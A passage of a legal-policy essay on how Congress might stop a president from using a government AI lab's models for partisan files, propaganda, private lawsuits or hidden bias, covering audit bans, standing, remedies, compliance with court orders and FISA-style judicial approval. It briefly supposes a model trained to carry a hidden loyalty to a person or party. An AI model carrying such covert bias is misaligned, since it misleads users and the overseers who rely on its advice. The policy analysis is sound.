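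### A ban on asking for an audit

The closest existing model is section 7217 of the tax code, the 1998 ban on White House requests for audits. The U.S. Code (2023) bars the president, the vice president, everyone who works in their offices and most of the cabinet from asking the IRS, "directly or indirectly," to "conduct or terminate an audit" of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's tax inspector general. Breaking the ban or failing to report a request can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison.

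Two features of the section are worth copying. It names the president, which matters because the Supreme Court has been reluctant to read general words such as "agency" as covering the president. It also applies regardless of motive, so a prosecutor would have to show only that the president wilfully made a forbidden request, not that the president wanted revenge. The White House can accept a rule that ignores motive because the IRS can open audits without its help.

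Section 7217 appears never to have led to a prosecution. That could mean that it deters people, that nobody reports improper requests, or that prosecutors who work for the president do not pursue them.

A dispute in 2026 exposed its weak points. In January President Trump, two of his sons and the family company sued the IRS for $10 billion over a leak of their tax records. He dropped the suit on 18 May under a settlement that, according to Tim Shaw (2026) of Thomson Reuters, also created a fund of nearly $1.8 billion. The next day Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, signed a one-page document declaring the IRS "forever barred" from pursuing past claims against the president, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's IRS Settlement Includes Dropping Tax Cases, Audits* (2026). More than $100 million may have been at stake in one audit of the president.

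Section 7217 covers cabinet members, but not the attorney general, whose office Blanche was filling. It also does not cover the president's personal lawyers or his sons. It would still apply if the president had asked Blanche to end the audits, since that would be an indirect request, but somebody would have to prove that he had asked. Just Security's *What Congress Should Do About the President's Sweetheart Deal* (2026) cites press reports that the president had discussed the audits and that his advisers received drafts. Other reports described White House officials as "blindsided", and Blanche said he took no part in the discussions about audits.

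Prosecutors must also bring charges under section 7217 within three years, so the deadline for a request made in May 2026 would normally be in May 2029, only about four months after the president's term ends. The advocacy group Public Citizen tried a quicker approach by warning IRS staff of their own legal risk if they ended audits because of a settlement.

The government abandoned the fund after an outcry from both parties but kept the protection from audits. In July a federal judge, Kathleen Williams, found that the protection had no basis in law, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Rules Trump IRS Immunity Deal Has No 'Basis in Law'*. She relied on the courts' inherent power to protect their own jurisdiction, according to an account published by the Office of Rep. Larson. She could act because the president had brought a lawsuit in her court. If the White House had simply telephoned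 the IRS, no judge could have acted on that basis. In late September an appeals court declined to block the sanctions she had imposed on the president, two of his lawyers and others (Jacob Gardenswartz, *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions*, 2026). The government has since asked the appeals court to reverse her order.

### Bans on secret influence and on propaganda

Congress has also banned some of the conduct in case B. It rewrote the law on covert action in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* now forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media".

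A definition earlier in the same section greatly narrows this ban, which otherwise seems right for an AI lab. A "covert action" is an activity meant to influence conditions "abroad" while hiding the government's role. The ban therefore covers a secret overseas operation whose real audience is American, but not a secret campaign aimed at voters in Ohio with no foreign element. The definition also excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and a White House would describe the files in case A as intelligence gathering.

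The ban carries no penalty of its own, and no court seems to have enforced it. Its effect depends on agency lawyers refusing to approve prohibited operations and on the congressional committees that receive reports of covert actions.

Congress regulates open messages through spending law. For decades, its annual spending bills have carried a rider (a condition on the use of money) that bars agencies from spending on "publicity or propaganda purposes" that Congress has not authorised. According to the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, applies the rider to partisan material, self-aggrandising communications and messages that hide their government source. There is no minimum amount, so under similar restrictions even a social media "like" can be a violation. This would matter for an AI lab, because sending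 one more message to one more voter costs almost nothing.

GAO has enforced the rider more often than anyone has enforced the other two bans, but only by publishing opinions. In 2004 it found that the health department had broken the rule with video segments on a new Medicare law that looked like independent news reports. It made similar findings about the Education Department in 2005 and the Environmental Protection Agency in 2015. Most of these findings concerned concealment rather than open partisanship, since GAO leaves agencies wide room to explain and defend their policies. The executive branch does not have to accept GAO's findings, and in 2005 the Justice Department told agencies to follow its own, narrower reading of the rider on video segments.

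Recent complaints concern messages that the government made openly. The watchdog group CREW's *Letter to Congressional Leadership Requesting Investigation under Anti Deficiency Act* (2025) quotes a statement on a housing department web page that "The Radical Left are going to shut down the government". In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked GAO to review a video for airports that blamed long queues on a "Democrat shutdown". Even if GAO agreed with a complaint, it could not take a message down or punish anyone.

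### Who holds a power that Congress gives to an officer?

Congress might name a decision-maker instead of banning uses, by writing that "the Director shall decide who may use the laboratory's models". Lawyers have argued for decades about whether such a law lets a president make the decision personally or dictate it to the Director.

In "Presidential Administration" (2001), Elena Kagan argued that when a statute gives a power to an executive official, courts should presume that Congress meant the official to remain subject to the president's direction, because Congress knows that such officials are the president's subordinates. In her view, Congress could rebut this presumption by writing the statute differently.

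Kevin Stack, a law professor, disagreed in "The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws" (2006). He pointed to statutes that give an officer a power expressly subject to the president's approval or direction. Those words would be unnecessary if giving the power to the officer alone meant the same thing. On his reading, a statute that names only the director leaves the decision with the director. The president can try to persuade the director, or fire them, but cannot make the decision in their place.

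Supporters of the unitary executive, the theory that all executive power belongs to the president, reply that Congress's wording does not matter because the Constitution already settles the question. *Slaughter* helps them, since it treats an officer's power as the president's own. But the case was about firing, and the Court did not decide whether a president may take over a decision that a statute assigns to someone else. An older precedent, *Kendall v. United States* (1838), goes against them, at least for duties that leave no discretion. The Court made the postmaster general credit mail contractors with a sum fixed under an act of Congress and rejected the argument that he answered only to the president.

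Much of this dispute has little practical effect when the president can fire the officials involved. In 1833 the law let the treasury secretary, not the president, decide whether to stop depositing federal money in the Second Bank of the United States. President Andrew Jackson wanted the deposits stopped, so he moved one secretary who opposed this to another department, fired the next for refusing, and appointed Roger Taney, who stopped them.

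A flat prohibition avoids the problem because it leaves no decision for the president to take over. Kagan and Stack disagreed about who may use a power that Congress has granted, but neither claimed that a president may use a power Congress has withheld. Even under the unitary theory, the president must carry out valid laws as Congress wrote them.

Before the Court decided *Slaughter*, Alisa Klein, a former Justice Department appellate lawyer, tried to build on this point in *Rethinking Removal Protections*. She imagined a law that distributes money to every state by formula and a president who wants to pay only the states his party controls. She argued that Congress could at least forbid the president to fire an officer for following the formula, since this protects the faithful execution of the law and takes no legitimate power from the president. The *Slaughter* majority did not discuss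 a protection this narrow, but it repeatedly said that the president may remove subordinates "at will," which leaves little room for one.

### Who decides what the ban means?

Lab staff would need to know whether a request was partisan, and the president has claimed the final say on such questions within the executive branch. In his February order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Executive Order 14215), President Trump (2025) declared that executive officials remain subject to the president's "ongoing supervision and control". Section 7, which the educators' association NAFSA reprints, makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees may not present a contrary reading of the law as the position of the United States without permission.

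Agencies had long treated formal Justice Department opinions as binding. The order gave the president's own opinions the same force and extended the rule to independent regulators.

Suppose the attorney general concluded that a ban on "partisan use" does not cover messages that tell voters what the president has achieved. The lab's general counsel might think this absurd, but the order would require the counsel to apply it at work. Courts could reject the opinion only if somebody brought a case, and until then it would govern what the lab did. Congress would therefore do better to describe forbidden acts so concretely that an attorney general could not plausibly redefine them.

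### Drafting a ban for the lab

A first attempt might read:

> No employee of the laboratory shall use its systems for the personal or partisan benefit of the President. The President shall not order such a use. Nothing in this section limits activities that protect national security.

A lawyer challenging the ban would start with its reliance on motive. Suppose a reporter has published classified documents and embarrassed the president, and the White House wants a profile of the reporter for both reasons. A ban on acts done purely for personal benefit would cover almost nothing, while a ban on acts that bring any personal benefit would cover almost every popular policy. Motive would also be very hard to prove, since the 2024 immunity decision bars courts from examining a president's motives when they separate official acts from unofficial ones. Congress can solve these problems as it did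 in section 7217, by banning an act that a witness could observe, whatever the reason for it.

The national security sentence is worse, because it would allow all of case A as soon as somebody invoked national security. Justice Jackson suspected that the framers left out general emergency powers because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Congress can drop the exception for election messages and private lawsuits, which have no plausible security purpose. The ban on compiling files on individuals needs a narrow exception for real investigations, which could follow the covert-action law. That law requires a written finding, which can be delayed by at most 48 hours in an emergency, and does not let the president approve an operation after the fact.

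The verb "order" is also too narrow, because it might not cover a hint or a request passed through someone else. A chief of staff could mention to the director that the president would like to know who is paying a senator's legal bills. The call could also come from a family member, a personal lawyer or, as the tax dispute showed, the attorney general.

Other gaps come from ordinary nouns and verbs. "Its systems" would not cover a copy of the model weights running at the Pentagon, and "employee" would not cover a contractor. The word "use" would miss case D entirely, because the lab would do the damage in training. A second attempt could close these gaps and still have three sentences, though they would be longer:

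> No one may use, train or alter any model the laboratory has built, or any copy of it, to help produce messages about a candidate, a party or the President's record for selected people in the United States, to assist the private business or lawsuits of the President or the President's family, or to make the model favour any person or party. The President, the Vice President, White House employees, heads of departments (including the Attorney General) and anyone acting for them may not directly or indirectly ask the laboratory to gather or analyse information about a particular person in the United States. But an agency that needs this for an investigation may request it in writing, stating the facts and the statute that justify it. These rules apply even if the act also serves another purpose. Anyone who receives a forbidden request must report it to the laboratory's inspector general and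 to Congress.

This version has drawbacks. The White House has good reasons to look into some individuals, such as people it may nominate for office. Congress could allow requests the person consents to, much as section 7217 lets the White House forward a taxpayer's written request. During a terrorist attack, the president would have to rely on the FBI to ask the lab about a suspect, and the FBI might need the 48 hours it is allowed before putting its reasons in writing.

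The second sentence is also the most likely to fail in court. The Constitution entitles the president to require written opinions from the heads of executive departments on the duties of their offices, and a president's lawyers would argue that Congress cannot stop the president from asking a subordinate a question. Section 7217 has imposed a similar ban since 1998, but no court has had to rule on it because no one has been prosecuted under it. Congress should therefore put each rule in its own section and provide that the others survive if a court strikes one down. A president might also sign the bill while declaring that parts of it do not bind the president. Under Executive Order 14215, lab staff would have to treat that declaration as the law.

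Better wording cannot ensure that someone will enforce the ban. A plaintiff would need standing, which means a concrete injury that a court can remedy, and a prosecutor would usually work for the president. The draft also leaves a loophole in case A. An FBI director who wanted to please the president could, without being asked, send the lab a written request with a statute and a page of alleged facts. The request would be on file, but nobody outside the executive branch would have checked whether the facts were true.

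## Who could sue over a forbidden use, and what could a court order?

If the FBI sent the lab a request based on invented facts, the person named in it would have the strongest reason to object. Suppose a senator from the opposition party hears from a reporter that the lab has compiled a profile of her from government records, and that the White House has a copy. She wants a judge to determine whether the file exists, order the lab to destroy it, and forbid the lab from making another. Several legal rules work against her, and most of them could end the case on their own.

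### Finding out, and showing an injury

Someone who wants to sue over a forbidden use first needs evidence that it happened. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, and the Privacy Act of 1974 lets people ask for records about themselves. But agencies can withhold classified and investigative material, and courts often let them refuse even to confirm that a record exists.

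Requests about less sensitive subjects can also take years. In April 2025 the watchdog group American Oversight asked for records on migrant detention at Guantánamo Bay, a policy the president had announced publicly. The group was still waiting in November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Sets 9 December Deadline for Trump Admin* (2026). A judge found that ICE had failed to comply with four orders to explain the delay. The Coast Guard had spent more than 14 months on five pages.

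If the senator sues on suspicion alone, she will probably lose on standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 surveillance law because they often spoke with people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, five to four. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' theory depended on five guesses in a row: that the government would target their contacts, use this law and not another, get the special surveillance court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs' own words.

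The plaintiffs had also paid for precautions, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money out of fear of surveillance. It relied on *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which it had rejected political activists' challenge to Army surveillance of civilians. The plaintiffs argued that the ruling would leave nobody able to challenge the law. The majority disagreed, and added that even if nobody could sue, that "is not a reason to find standing."

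The senator's claim is stronger than that of the *Clapper* plaintiffs in one respect, because she says the file already exists and is about her. She still has to prove it, and may only be able to do so through a leak. Just over three months after *Clapper*, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a secret order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, relied on that order to sue. In 2015 an appeals court held that the ACLU had standing and that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

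Proof of one past file would still not be enough to get a court order covering future conduct. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court found that the users had not linked particular removals to particular officials, or shown that the same thing was likely to happen to them again soon. If the senator's private finances appeared in a newspaper, she would likewise have to show that the information came from the lab's file and not from a reporter's own research.

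### A law that lets her sue

An injured person also needs a law that allows the lawsuit. The usual one is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets anyone "aggrieved" by an agency's action go to federal court. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a dispute over the census, the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under this act. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it refused to review the closure of a naval shipyard. It held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review a choice that a statute leaves to the president's discretion.

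The senator should therefore sue the lab and its director. That works only if the lab is an agency, which is not guaranteed. The law that created Amtrak, the passenger railway, says that Amtrak is not an agency. The Administrative Procedure Act also allows suits only over "final" action, which usually means a decision with legal consequences. A profile in a database may have no legal consequences, even if it could do a lot of damage.

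Courts sometimes hear a claim that officials acted wholly outside their powers even when no statute provides for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court limited this route in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), after Texas and a local landowner challenged a licence to store nuclear waste. The claim succeeds only if an agency acts "in excess of its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute, and only if Congress has not already provided an adequate way into court. The opinion likened such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*). *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts thought the ruling could also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

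The senator could be one of the few plaintiffs who meet this test, provided Congress had explicitly banned profiles of named people. A duty to run the lab "in the public interest" would give her no specific prohibition to cite.

The wording of the exceptions matters as much. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA dismissed an employee after he told the agency that he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard to apply, so the employee could not challenge his dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, although he could still argue that it violated the Constitution. If Congress let the lab's director help with any investigation he "deems advisable", the senator would lose her statutory claim in the same way. She could still argue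 that the lab had violated the First Amendment by punishing her for her political speech, but she would have to prove that motive.

### Secrets, money and the reach of an order

The government would probably then invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without any judge having read it. When it became public decades later, the families found signs of poor maintenance and little that looked secret.

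The privilege also defeated opponents of the Vietnam War who sued over Operation CHAOS, the CIA's programme against domestic dissidents. They claimed that the CIA had passed their names to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepted foreign communications. In 1982 an appeals court in Washington held that they could not show standing because the privilege prevented them from learning whether the NSA had intercepted their messages. Congress had published the outline of the programme six years earlier. The senator could lose in the same way, because the secrecy of the file could prevent her from proving that it had harmed her.

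Money would be hard to recover too. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a president never owes damages for official acts. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst, had sued the former president after losing his post for telling Congress about cost overruns. Aides have weaker protection, but a plaintiff still needs Congress's permission for most damages suits against individual federal officers. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and, when he complained, had prompted a tax audit of him. The Court did not let him sue for damages over either act.

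The Privacy Act lets people sue an agency for keeping records of how they exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. But in 2012 the Supreme Court read the Act's "actual damages" to mean financial loss, so a senator who had suffered only humiliation would get no damages.

An order to delete the file might help only her. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone, and that an injunction should give complete relief to the people who sued. The other senators and reporters with files would need their own lawsuits or a class action, and most would not know they had a reason to sue. The Court left open whether a judge can set aside an agency's action as a whole under the Administrative Procedure Act, which is another reason to make sure the lab counts as an agency.

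### How the other three cases would fare

Case B has a close precedent from the 2026 midterm campaign. On 19 September the border agency asked for an extra $20 million to commemorate border security, and the White House budget office approved the request about 95 minutes later, according to RedState's *Federal Judge Throws a Wrench Into Trump's $20 Million Ad Blitz* (2026). Four days later, government ads praising the president began airing on television, one of which closely resembled an ad from his 2024 campaign. The advocacy group Common Cause, a union and its political committee, and a Democratic candidate for Alabama's legislature sued.

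On 11 October Judge Jennifer Rochon ordered the government to stop. She found that the plaintiffs had standing because the advertisements could put rival candidates and groups at a disadvantage. She also thought the spending probably broke two rules, including the annual ban on propaganda. That ban had led only to published opinions at the Government Accountability Office, so the order shows that it can do more when someone is able to sue. The order came only four days after the complaint, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

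The advertisements had already aired more than 16,000 times by 8 October, at an estimated cost of $15.4 million. A second judge, Loren AliKhan, issued a similar order at the Democratic National Committee's request less than a week before the election. After the vote, both judges declined to impose lasting bans. AliKhan wrote that the midterms "have come and gone", according to CBS News' *Judge declines to issue long-term ban on taxpayer-funded pro-Trump ads* (2026). The government had not defended the spending as legal at the first hearing, so neither case produced a final ruling on the law.

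These plaintiffs could sue because the advertisements ran on national television and carried the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government". In case B, the lab would send each voter a different message and could leave out the sponsor. A rival candidate would have the same kind of injury but might never see the messages, or might collect a few but be unable to show who wrote them.

In case C, the most obvious plaintiff is the president's opponent in the private lawsuit. She would not necessarily need a new case, because the judge already hearing the dispute can police the parties' conduct, as Judge Williams did over the president's tax settlement. But the rules that keep a lawyer's drafts confidential would usually hide the lab's part in writing them. Competitors of the family company could also sue. In 2017 hotels and restaurants sued, claiming that the president's businesses were drawing customers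 through unconstitutional payments from governments. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2019, but the Supreme Court ended it as moot after he left office in 2021, with no ruling on whether the payments were lawful.

Case D would rarely reach a court. Everyone who relies on the model has the same complaint, and judges leave injuries shared by the whole public to the political process. Someone who lost a federal grant because of the model's advice would have a personal injury, but she would need to learn of the hidden loyalty and show that it had affected her application.

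### Why the importers won

Courts do enforce statutes against presidents, sometimes with serious consequences for the president. In early 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six to three that the act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*). The majority said that it was only fulfilling the limited role that the Constitution gives to judges.

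The importers had nearly all the advantages in court that the senator lacks. The tariffs were public, and the government sent each importer a bill, so nobody could dispute the injury or its cause. Judges could decide the main question, what a statute meant, without secret evidence. Congress had also set up a specialised court for tariff disputes.

Choosing the right court still mattered. Two groups of importers had won in different courts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The toy company Learning Resources had sued in an ordinary federal court, and the Supreme Court sent its case back with instructions to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction, the National Agricultural Law Center reports. The importers who had sued in the trade court won. Both lower courts had put their decisions on hold, so the government kept collecting the tariffs for nearly nine months after the first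 decision. A similar delay could do lasting harm to a journalist whose file was being circulated, because that can't be undone the way a tariff can be refunded.

The steel companies that defeated President Truman in court in 1952 had similar advantages. He had seized their mills openly, and the Supreme Court ruled in less than two months.

### What Congress could repair

**An express right to sue.** Congress could let anyone whom the lab profiles in breach of the ban sue the lab and the officials involved. The law should state that the lab is an agency and expressly waive the government's immunity from lawsuits. Without that waiver, a suit can fail even if the plaintiff proves the violation. Two lawyers showed that the government had wiretapped them without a warrant, but in 2012 an appeals court threw out their award because the surveillance law did not clearly allow claims against the United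 States.

However, Congress cannot remove the requirement that a plaintiff be injured. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could sue because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, even though a statute gave them a claim. Justice Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

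A secret profile in the lab's database looks much like that letter, but the Court did accept that intrusion into someone's private affairs is a harm in itself. Congress should therefore base the claim on the lab's search through private records, which harms the senator when it happens, whoever reads the result. This is not certain to work, because in 2025 lower courts disagreed about whether officials' unauthorised access to personal records was enough of an injury to sue. The claim would be weakest against a profile that drew only on her speeches and public posts.

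**Fixed damages.** The tax law already sets a minimum of $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure of a return, so taxpayers don't have to prove a loss. If the same rule applied to the lab, $1,000 would matter little to one senator, but paying it to each of 100,000 people would cost $100 million. *TransUnion* limits this remedy too, since only people with a concrete injury could collect. The public would also pay the damages through taxes. *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* left open whether Congress could expressly make a president liable, but after the 2024 decision on criminal immunity, the present Court is unlikely to uphold such a law.

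**Compulsory notice** would probably help the senator most, because without it she may never get to court. In criminal investigations, a judge must normally ensure that the people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days after it ends, but can postpone the notice for good reason. Congress could require the same whenever an agency asked the lab about a named person in the United States, and have a court official send the notice. The Supreme Court has traced the president's control over classified information to the Constitution itself, so a law that always forced the government to alert a suspected spy would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A judge would therefore need the power to delay notice. The requirement would also miss any request that the lab kept off its records.

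Since 1980, federal judges have used special procedures for classified evidence in criminal trials, such as approving a summary in place of a document. If the government will not release what a fair trial needs, the judge can dismiss the charge. A civil version could let the judge examine the senator's file in private and, if the government refused to produce it, treat the disputed fact as proved. A court did something similar in 1973, when it inferred political interference at the IRS from the White House's failure to hand over documents. In a 2022 case about FBI surveillance of Muslims in California, the Supreme Court held that existing surveillance law does not displace the state secrets privilege. Congress would therefore need to say plainly that a new law overrides the privilege, and the Court has not decided whether Congress can do that.

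The False Claims Act lets a private person sue someone who has defrauded the government, in the government's name, and keep part of the money. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such a person has standing, because the government has in effect assigned them a share of its claim. This kind of lawsuit suits case C, where the family company or its lawyers would owe the government for the lab's work, but not case A, where the wrongdoer is the government. The Justice Department can usually get the lawsuit dismissed if it steps in. A growing constitutional objection, which a federal judge in Florida accepted in 2024, is that these plaintiffs exercise executive power without a proper appointment. *Slaughter* strengthens that objection, because the president cannot fire the plaintiffs.

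**Standing for a house of Congress.** In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members of Congress challenged a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because their claimed loss of legislative power was too abstract and too widely shared. It noted that neither house had authorised them to sue, which leaves some room for a case by a whole house. The safest provision would let either house sue to enforce a subpoena for the lab's records, because a refusal to comply would injure that house directly. A general right to sue whenever the president broke the lab's statute would probably fail. Neither right would help while the president's party controlled both houses.

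### Do officials obey the orders?

All these repairs assume that officials obey court orders. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reported the Associated Press's review of court records from the administration's first 15 months. District judges found that officials had violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits over policy, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations over the full terms of other recent presidents.

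Of the 31, officials eventually backed down in about a third. In 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or did both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told the Associated Press that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". The reversals partly support him, but the government must obey an order until a higher court lifts it.

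Other tallies use different tests. NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025) reports a July 2025 *Washington Post* count in which officials had defied, delayed or manipulated rulings in 57 of 165 lawsuits, a looser standard than a judge's finding of a violation. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025, updated 2026) lists 34 cases in which judges raised concerns about compliance, and separately at least 740 cases brought by immigration detainees.

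The detention cases show how many court orders officials can violate. Minnesota's chief federal judge listed at least 96 orders that officials had violated in 74 cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over 'Unimaginable' Failures* (2026) reports that a corrected list in February 2026 had 210 violations in 143 cases. Some of these violations were probably caused by disorder rather than defiance. In December Judge Jason Pulliam, a Trump appointee, accepted that officials had not meant to break his order when they deported a man to Honduras, and he did not hold them in contempt. In September another judge found the government in contempt for deporting an asylum-seeker in violation of three orders, according to ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026).

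The campaign advertisements also continued after Judge Rochon's order. Two of them ran in nearly 400 slots that evening, according to Common Dreams' *Trump DOJ Apologizes After Taxpayer-Funded Propaganda Ads Defy Judge's Order to Stop*. The Justice Department apologised and said its lawyers had not seen the emailed order until the next morning.

The plaintiffs caught that violation within a day because a private company tracks television advertising. Nobody outside the lab could check whether it had deleted the senator's file, since a copy fits on a memory stick. A judge could accept a sworn statement from the lab, but Just Security lists 90 cases since January 2025 in which judges distrusted what the government told them. The judge could instead send an expert with a security clearance to inspect the lab, though the inspection would be of little use unless the lab kept logs that its own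 managers could not alter.

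## Could sensitive uses require a judge's approval in advance?

A lawsuit over the senator's file could begin only after the lab had compiled it. Congress could instead require the government to get a judge's approval before the lab ran its systems on her. Police already need that approval for a wiretap, and since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has required it for most electronic spying on foreign agents inside the United States. FISA's long record, including some serious failures, shows how a similar rule could work at an AI lab.

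### The Keith case

In 1968 a bomb damaged a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the government charged Lawrence Plamondon, a member of the radical White Panthers. FBI agents had overheard him on a wiretap that Attorney General John Mitchell approved without asking a judge. The Justice Department argued that the president could order such wiretaps to protect the country from domestic subversion. Judge Damon Keith rejected the argument, and the Supreme Court agreed with him 8–0 in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the Keith case.

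Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the officials who investigate and prosecute people should not be the only ones to decide when to listen in on them. He thought political dissenters were most at risk, because "domestic security" is a vague idea and a government can easily see its critics as a threat. Powell left open whether the president needs a warrant to spy on foreign powers and their agents. Congress answered that question with FISA, after the spying scandals of the Nixon years.

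### How the government gets a FISA order

An application passes through several people before anyone starts listening:

1. **An agent swears to the facts.** The application identifies the target, explains why the agent believes the target is a foreign power or its agent, and lists the phones or accounts to monitor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). It also sets out "minimisation" rules, which limit what agents may collect, keep and share about Americans.
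2. **A senior official certifies the purpose.** Often this is the FBI director, who must state that the government wants foreign intelligence and could not reasonably get it by ordinary methods.
3. **The attorney general approves.** A few senior deputies can do this too.
4. **A judge decides.** The Chief Justice assigns eleven district judges to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. One of them must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge cannot base that finding about an American solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech.
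5. **The order runs out.** An order against an American lasts at most 90 days, and the government must apply again to renew it.

In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance at once but must tell a judge and apply for approval within seven days. If the judge refuses, the government must stop and generally cannot use what it collected.

The president can fire everyone who signs the application, so the judge is the first person in the process whose job does not depend on the president.

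The Department of Justice (2026) gives two sets of figures for 2025. By the courts' count, the government proposed 257 applications for surveillance or searches. Judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright. By the department's own count, the government filed 254 final applications, 250 of which asked for electronic surveillance. Judges approved all 250, eight of them with changes. The counts differ because the government must send the court a draft at least seven days ahead, and it often rewrites or withdraws a draft that a judge questions.

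Critics long called the court a rubber stamp because it refused only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 final applications between 1979 and 2012. The newer count makes that charge harder to defend, though outsiders can't tell whether the 82 modifications were important. Neither count shows whether the facts in the applications were true.

### Carter Page and the other files

The best-known failure concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Between October 2016 and June 2017, judges approved four successive orders to monitor him as a suspected Russian agent. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

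The FBI had relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose work the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign had indirectly funded. It did not tell the judges when Steele's main source contradicted those reports. It also left out that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had told the agency about some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" and later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias led the FBI to open the investigation, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two orders had lacked a sufficient basis.

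Horowitz then examined 29 other applications to see whether Page's case was unusual. FBI rules required agents to keep a file supporting every fact they gave the court. Four of the files were missing, and the other 25 applications all had apparent errors or unsupported statements, an average of about 20 each. The Justice Department considered only a handful of the errors serious enough to matter. Even so, the judges had been relying on a fact-checking system that agents routinely neglected.

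Congress tightened the rules in 2024. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, applicants must now certify that an application is accurate and complete, include known facts that could clear the target, and disclose when information comes from a political source. The same judge must generally handle renewals against an American.

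In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, the newsletter writer Locke Step argues that Horowitz could count the errors in the Page case only because agents had put their claims in sworn applications. Step concludes that a judge's approval has value, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that it is worthless. The argument is a good reason to want sworn applications at the lab, but this check works after the harm. Horowitz reported more than three years after the first order, and he looked closely because the case had become a national scandal.

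### Searching messages the government already has

ODNI estimates that the government targeted 606 people under individual FISA orders in 2025, of whom 49 were Americans or permanent residents. That year the government had about 350,000 targets under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. A judge approves the categories and procedures once a year without seeing individual names.

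When a foreigner under surveillance writes to an American, the government collects that message too. For years, FBI staff could search the collected messages for an American's name without a judge's approval. Locke Step cites a 2022 surveillance court opinion documenting more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up people arrested at the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign.

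This is very close to case A. The searches collected no new information, and a lab running its models over existing government records would not need to collect any either.

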